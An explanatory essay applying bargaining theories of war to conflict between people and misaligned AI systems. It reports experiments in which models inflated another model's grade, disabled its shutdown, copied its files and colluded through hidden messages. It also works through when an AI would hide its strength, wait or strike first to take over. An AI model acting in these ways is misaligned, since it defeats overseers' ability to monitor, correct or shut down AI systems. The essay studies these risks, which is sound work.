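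Early chess games in which people had computer help support the idea that access to the same tools evens out a contest. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer. About a month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who also had computer help. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust in which position.

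But as chess engines have improved, people have contributed less to teams of a person and an engine. Such teams are still very hard to beat, but mainly because of the engine. A person who overrules a modern engine usually makes the move worse, and in top-level correspondence chess, where players may use engines, nearly every game is now a draw.

If real-world conflicts follow the same pattern, people's safety will depend on having AI systems about as good as the hostile one, and on trusting them enough to follow their advice. Barak and Edelman want an adviser to explain how each decision will improve something people can measure, such as revenue. This protects people against bad advice, but explaining each decision takes time, and a faster opponent wouldn't have to wait.

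The second-best AI system could also be well behind the best one. Understanding AI predicts that rival companies will catch up with the first superhuman system within a few months. At the recent pace of progress on METR's software tasks, a rival four months behind could handle tasks about half as long as the leader could. That gap might not matter if people have far more hardware and legal authority. Online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AI systems "a dicey affair", a weaker claim than the book's title.

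### Would AI systems side with one another?

Karnofsky doubts that having more AI systems would create a balance of power that protects people. If the systems all have goals that differ from people's and are willing to cooperate with each other, the ones people rely on for defense would strengthen the side against people. He says it isn't clear whether AI systems would find it easier to cooperate with each other than with people, but he thinks it's reasonably likely if developers build them in very similar ways.

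To side with each other, misaligned AI systems would need similar goals, an agreement they could trust, or a general tendency to help other AI systems. Otherwise, a system that wants to calculate the decimals of π gains nothing if one that wants to make paper clips takes over the world. It might do better by warning people about the other system, if they would reward it with computing power.

Potter and colleagues found what looks like such a tendency. All eight models they tested sometimes acted to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to and doing so conflicted with their task. Some gave the other model a passing grade it hadn't earned, disabled its shutdown, or moved its files to another server. The rate reached 99% in some conditions. The behavior was more common when the models had worked together well, but occurred even when the other model had been uncooperative. Models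 also protected themselves more when another model was present.

The researchers told Fortune (2026) that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". A model that is reluctant to harm anyone should also be reluctant to help a hostile AI system harm people, whereas a model with a special loyalty to AI systems might help it. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the research center at the University of California, Berkeley, says that the term "peer-preservation" only describes the behavior and does not imply that the models have genuine intentions.

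*Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tested these explanations by replacing the other AI model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the level of protection didn't differ significantly between the human and the AI model. The paper concludes that the behavior doesn't appear to be loyalty to AI systems in particular.

The follow-up also repeated some of the original experiments on five models. In most scenarios, the models again gave more protection to colleagues they had worked with well, but the size of the effect varied. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and giving models more time to reason increased the behavior in some and reduced it in others. Another AI model scored many of the transcripts, and one reader said the results were very hard to interpret without seeing them.

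This is reassuring about loyalty but worrying for supervision. People will probably want AI systems to watch other AI systems, because nobody can read everything that millions of copies write. An AI system that raises other systems' grades to save them from being shut down is a poor supervisor, whatever its reasons. Some Claude models openly refused to help shut down another model. That also interferes with human control, but people can see a refusal and give the job to someone else.

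AI systems can also cooperate because they benefit from it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers had already observed collusion between fairly simple AI systems in real markets. It also describes experiments in which language models colluded through hidden messages without any explicit incentive, in some cases after being told not to. Covert communication may emerge because it improves the models' scores on their task.

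*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether 12 language models playing competitive games would accept secret tools for cooperating with one opponent at the expense of the others. Agents often accepted, even when they acknowledged that the tools were unfair. How often they accepted depended on their objective in the game and on how the offer described the tools. An agent that refused a tool described as unfair might accept the same tool when the offer left that description out.

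Those agents were trying to win a game at other players' expense, so the results don't show that AI systems would unite against people. They suggest that an AI system's willingness to cooperate depends on what it stands to gain and how the offer is presented, in which case people could make offers too. The agents that jointly attacked Hugging Face shared a developer and a task, and hundreds of others in the same position didn't take part. None of these experiments tested the most important choice here, which is whether a model would side with people or with an AI system whose goals differ from its own.

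People can make such an alliance less likely by relying on AI systems that differ from each other. Suppose three AI systems watch for an attempt to take power, and each would miss or ignore it 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail in one of every 1,000 attempts. If there is also a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all fail, all three fail in about 51 of every 1,000. Three copies of the same model would offer even less protection, because they would probably fail together nearly every time one of them did. Developers who train their models on much the same data, with similar methods, may be losing some of this protection without noticing.

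## Would the stronger side fight, wait or make a deal?

An AI system that could beat people and any AI systems helping them might still do better by not fighting. Fighting destroys things that both sides want, and even the likely winner can lose. Political scientists study the same puzzle in states, which sometimes go to war even though a settlement would have left both sides better off.

### Why a likely winner might settle

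The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from a simple model. Two sides, A and B, are dividing something worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*, whoever wins. So fighting is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B, and both prefer any deal in which

*p* − *a* < A's share < *p* + *b*

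This set of deals is called the bargaining range. The philosopher Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to AI systems and people.

Suppose the winner of a conflict takes everything at stake, which is worth 1 to each side. An AI system would win with probability 0.8, and the losses from fighting would be 0.05 for the AI system and 0.10 for people. Fighting is then worth 0.75 to the AI system and 0.10 to people, so both prefer any deal that gives the AI system between 0.75 and 0.90 and leaves people the rest. If they settle on 0.82, the AI system gains 0.07 compared with fighting, and people keep 0.18 instead of 0.10.

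This range is 0.15 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. Raising the AI system's chance of winning shifts the range in its favor but doesn't by itself eliminate it. In this model, a stronger AI system gets better terms, but war doesn't become more likely.

However, a deal that avoids war can have terrible terms for people and could leave them disempowered. If the AI system's chance of winning rises to 0.99 and its losses from fighting fall to 0.01, fighting is worth 0.98 to it, so people can keep at most 0.02. They might even have to accept nothing, because a 1% chance of winning isn't worth the 0.10 they would lose by fighting.

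Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He compares much stronger systems to people who step on anthills, because the stronger side's losses from fighting shrink toward zero as the gap in power grows. The case for bargaining is therefore weakest for the superintelligence in premise 1.

### When each side expects to win

A deal requires the two sides to roughly agree on how likely each is to win. Suppose the AI system puts its chance of winning at 90%, while people put it at 60%. Suppose also that by fighting, whoever wins, the AI system would lose the equivalent of 5% of what is at stake and people would lose 10%. The AI system then won't accept less than 85% of what is at stake, and people won't give up more than 70%, so they can't make a deal. With these losses, bargaining fails whenever the AI system's estimate of its own chance is more than 15 percentage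 points above people's estimate.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Nobody can turn a benchmark score into a chance of winning a war, and there has been no earlier war between people and AI systems to learn from. Weapons that work on people may do nothing to software. Some people may assume that AI systems will always be docile, and so put their own chance of winning at 100%.

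The stronger side could try to correct the mistake by showing what it can do, but it may lose its advantage by doing so. Fearon's example is the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces, but explaining its plan would have helped Russia prepare.

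An AI system would find it even harder to make a deal. If it proved its strength by revealing a weakness in people's defenses, they could fix the weakness. They could also switch the system off, which a state usually can't do to a rival that reveals a new weapon.

Better information doesn't always lead to peace. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted. People who learned an AI system's true goals might likewise conclude that no deal was worth making.

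### Promises about a changing future

Two sides can agree on the odds and still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose people have an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year. The stake is worth 1 each year, and whoever wins a war this year gets it in both years. The costs are the same as before.

Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.8 − 0.10 = 1.5 to people. If they make a deal instead, the AI system can offer them at most the whole stake this year, worth 1. But next year fighting will be worth 0.85 to the AI system, so it will leave people no more than 0.15. The best deal people can count on is therefore worth 1.15, so they do better by attacking.

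Both sides would prefer a deal in which people keep 0.8 each year to a war. People would get 1.6 in total and the AI system 0.4, compared with the 0.35 it can expect from a war now. But the AI system can't guarantee that it will keep to the deal once it is stronger.

If the AI system's chance of winning rose only from 20% to 30%, people could get up to 1 this year and at least 0.6 next year. Together these could come to 1.6, more than the 1.5 people would expect from fighting, so they could do better by waiting. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power explain several kinds of war that political scientists had treated separately.

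Fearon adds that the declining side in such a case fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it also fears an attack. People might shut down an AI system for this reason even if they were sure it would never use violence.

According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), large, rapid economic shifts of this kind are very rare between states. They may be normal for AI systems, since the length of software tasks that AI models can complete has recently doubled about every four months. Goldstein adds that AI systems may gain new abilities suddenly and may speed up their own development. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because they leave less time to adjust a deal than gradual changes do.

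Some of the things people and AI systems would bargain over are sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted to defend Leningrad. Fearon says one main reason was that the Finns didn't trust him not to use the islands to demand more. Similarly, an AI system that accepts an off switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, and people who give one up may never get it back.

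An advantage to striking first can leave no deal that both sides would keep. Suppose the AI system would win with probability 0.9 if it attacked first but 0.7 if people did. After allowing for each side's losses in a fight, suppose the AI system would need at least 0.85 of what is in dispute to refrain from attacking, while people would attack if they had to give it more than 0.80. Any split would then leave at least one side better off attacking.

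Expecting to deal with each other for a long time wouldn't deter a surprise attack, because a side that loses everything in one can't punish the attacker later. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages between states are often this large, and thinks they more often make other problems harder to solve. They could be larger between people and an AI system. People may be able to stop the system easily before it has copied itself to many places, and the system would gain a lot from acting before anyone suspected it.

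Even a deal that both sides keep can take a lot of resources to protect. Suppose the AI system gets 0.85 from a deal but expects to use 0.12 guarding against people who might break it. That leaves 0.73, so it would do better to fight for 0.75. Powell describes a similar problem for states that have to keep paying for large armies to deter each other.

### Where would either side stop?

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as whether an AI system has an off switch. Powell argues that even when the stake can't be divided, there is an agreement both sides prefer to fighting. In principle, if the AI system had an 80% chance of winning a war, the two sides could instead hold a lottery that gave it an 80% chance of getting its way. Each side would have the same odds as in a war without the destruction, but the main difficulty would be getting the loser to honor the result.

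If war begins, the two sides may still want to limit it. States often do this by keeping to lines that both sides recognize, such as rivers, coastlines, or the difference between nuclear and ordinary weapons. Goldstein worries that people and AI systems would have few such lines. AI systems may have no civilians or territory that people could spare in return for AI systems sparing theirs, and the AI systems' data centers may be inside human cities.

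He illustrates the problem with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is then worthwhile only if a side is more than 50% confident that the other will too.

Fearon thinks two states could usually solve this sort of problem by talking, and people and AI systems can talk. But in Goldstein's game, a side that plans total war also gains if its opponent holds back. That side would promise restraint too, so a promise of restraint would be weak evidence of what the side making it would do.

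Goldstein argues that all these failures are more likely between people and AI systems than between states. Rapid shifts in power seem the most serious, because they can cause a war even when both sides have accurate information and want to avoid one. Missing dividing lines matter less at first, since they mainly affect how far a war spreads.

### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreements about strength, Goldstein recommends simulated conflicts, better tests of the abilities that matter in war, and research into how AI systems reach decisions. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyze information much as people do. To reduce shifts in power, he would limit how fast AI capabilities grow and prevent AI systems from improving AI systems.

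Limits on growth address the most serious problem, but developers and governments would all have to accept them. If one country slowed down alone, it might only change which AI system people had to bargain with. Developers already use AI systems in their research, so banning that use would also make them give up something they value.

Goldstein suggests drawing a clear line between military and civilian AI systems, or even giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Another idea is to publish a "price list" in advance that matches each human city to a group of computers people would destroy in retaliation for an attack on it. A territory could give both sides a border to respect, but it could also shift power to the AI systems by giving them a place to build things that people couldn't easily inspect.

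He also proposes letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, because democracies rarely fight each other. But that record comes entirely from human democracies. It is also unclear how many votes an AI system should have if it can copy itself.

### Would trade protect people?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under current law, an AI company will want to switch off or reprogram a system whose goals differ somewhat from its own, and the system will want to prevent this. Each side's best move is then to disable the other permanently, even though both would prefer peace. As a remedy, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

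A treaty in which both sides promised not to attack wouldn't solve this, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down wouldn't be enough either, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as the systems improved. But courts could enforce many small contracts, such as trades of computing power for medical research. Each successful trade would give both sides more to lose from a war.

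In the bargaining model, the prospect of losing trade makes fighting less attractive to the AI system. If future trade with people were worth 0.20 to the system in the original example, it would accept as little as 0.55 instead of 0.75.

For this to work, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage would let people keep trading even if AI systems became better at every job. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

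| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Hours for 30 of each without trade | Hours for 30 of each with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But if Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both countries get the same food for less work.

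Yudkowsky objects that this calculation assumes both countries go on existing. Suppose an AI system could gain 5 units a year by trading with a group of people, or 100 by using their land and energy itself. Trading is better than ignoring them, but taking the land and energy is better still. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the LessWrong forum, discusses one of his examples. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work didn't always cover the cost of their hay.

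He also rejects the hope that a superintelligence would spare Earth because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Leaving that light for people would be like Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford the gift, but he has no reason to make it unless he wants to.

Yudkowsky's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight as a gift. A bargain could be different, because the superintelligence would benefit from leaving the sunlight if it stood to lose more by removing people than it would gain. The two arguments also concern different opponents, since Salib and Goldstein are writing about moderately powerful systems, which would suffer heavy losses taking what people own, while Yudkowsky is writing about systems that could surround the Sun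 with solar collectors.

Trade therefore gives people extra protection while they can still defend what they own, and much less after that. Trade can also create a reason to fight. Monteiro and Debs note that it supports peace only when the partners don't fear being cut off. An AI system that depended on human chip factories might want to seize them before people could stop selling it chips.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

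Another argument for coexistence comes from biology. Species with different aims rarely destroy each other, and most of their relationships fall into three groups:

- **Mutualism:** Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, which the wolves could easily eat. The leading explanation is that the monkeys help the wolves find rodents and the wolves keep other predators away. People likewise protect bees because they pollinate crops.
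- **Avoidance:** People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer usually just moves away.
- **Indifference:** People pay almost no attention to most plankton.

Supporters of this argument accept that a superintelligence could destroy people more easily. But they say it could also cooperate with people or avoid them more easily, so greater ability is no reason to expect a worse outcome. People can't hire ants to work in small spaces because they can't explain the job to them, but an AI system could explain to people what it wanted.

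The peaceful record between most pairs of species is a fair objection to the assumption that a stronger agent always attacks a weaker one. But most of those pairs never compete for anything important, so their record is little help in estimating the risk from a system that wants the land and electricity people are using. People felt no hostility toward the many rainforest species they destroyed; they wanted the land for something else.

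Greater ability may make some options more attractive than others. If people could pollinate crops more cheaply with machines, they would have less reason to protect bees. Even a system with a harmless-sounding goal, such as mastering Go, has a reason to want more computers, because computing power is useful for many different goals. This is an example of instrumental convergence.

Supporters of the argument also accept some outcomes that many people would consider a defeat. They suggest that an AI system might domesticate people, and that domesticated animals often get more food and safety than wild ones. But domesticated people would be disempowered even if they were well fed.

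### When would an AI system wait?

Waiting helps an AI system if its position is improving faster than its chance of being stopped is accumulating. Suppose it has a 30% chance of winning now and an 80% chance in three years. Each year there is a 20% chance that people replace it first, in which case its goals get nothing. Its chance of surviving until then and winning is

0.8 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.41

This is better than the 30% chance of success from acting now, so the AI system should wait. If the yearly chance of replacement were 30%, waiting would give it only a 27% chance of success, and it should act now. The two options are about equal when the yearly chance of replacement is 28%.

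As people grow more dependent on AI systems, they become less willing to switch them off, which makes waiting more attractive to an AI system. But the system could lose its only opportunity by waiting if a rival AI with different goals might take control next year, or if people's defenses are expected to improve.

An AI system faces a serious risk of being replaced under current practice, because developers regularly retire their models. Salib and Goldstein note that a system whose goals overlap 40% with its owner's is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap 80%. Keeping a low profile might not protect the system. Yudkowsky observes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another.

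But being replaced matters less to a system that expects its successor to share its goals. Such a system could leave the conflict to a later model with a better chance of winning.

People face the same choice about timing. Preventive wars between states are expensive, but switching off an AI system early may cost only some revenue. Early action is therefore much more attractive to people than it usually is to a declining state, which also gives an AI system a strong reason to hide its strength and goals.

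A credible offer could change the AI system's decision. In the example with a 20% yearly risk, any guaranteed share above 0.41 would be better for it than waiting to fight, even if we ignore its losses from fighting. But to get such an offer, it would probably have to reveal that its goals differed from people's, and people could then retrain it instead of giving it a share.

Distrust can prevent bargaining altogether. Fearon, in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, notes that from January 1943 the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from Germany, largely because they thought no deal with Hitler would hold. He also notes that many long conflicts end in negotiated settlements. Those settlements are possible because both sides have survived long enough to negotiate. Neither side could count on surviving that long if the first attack might be decisive.
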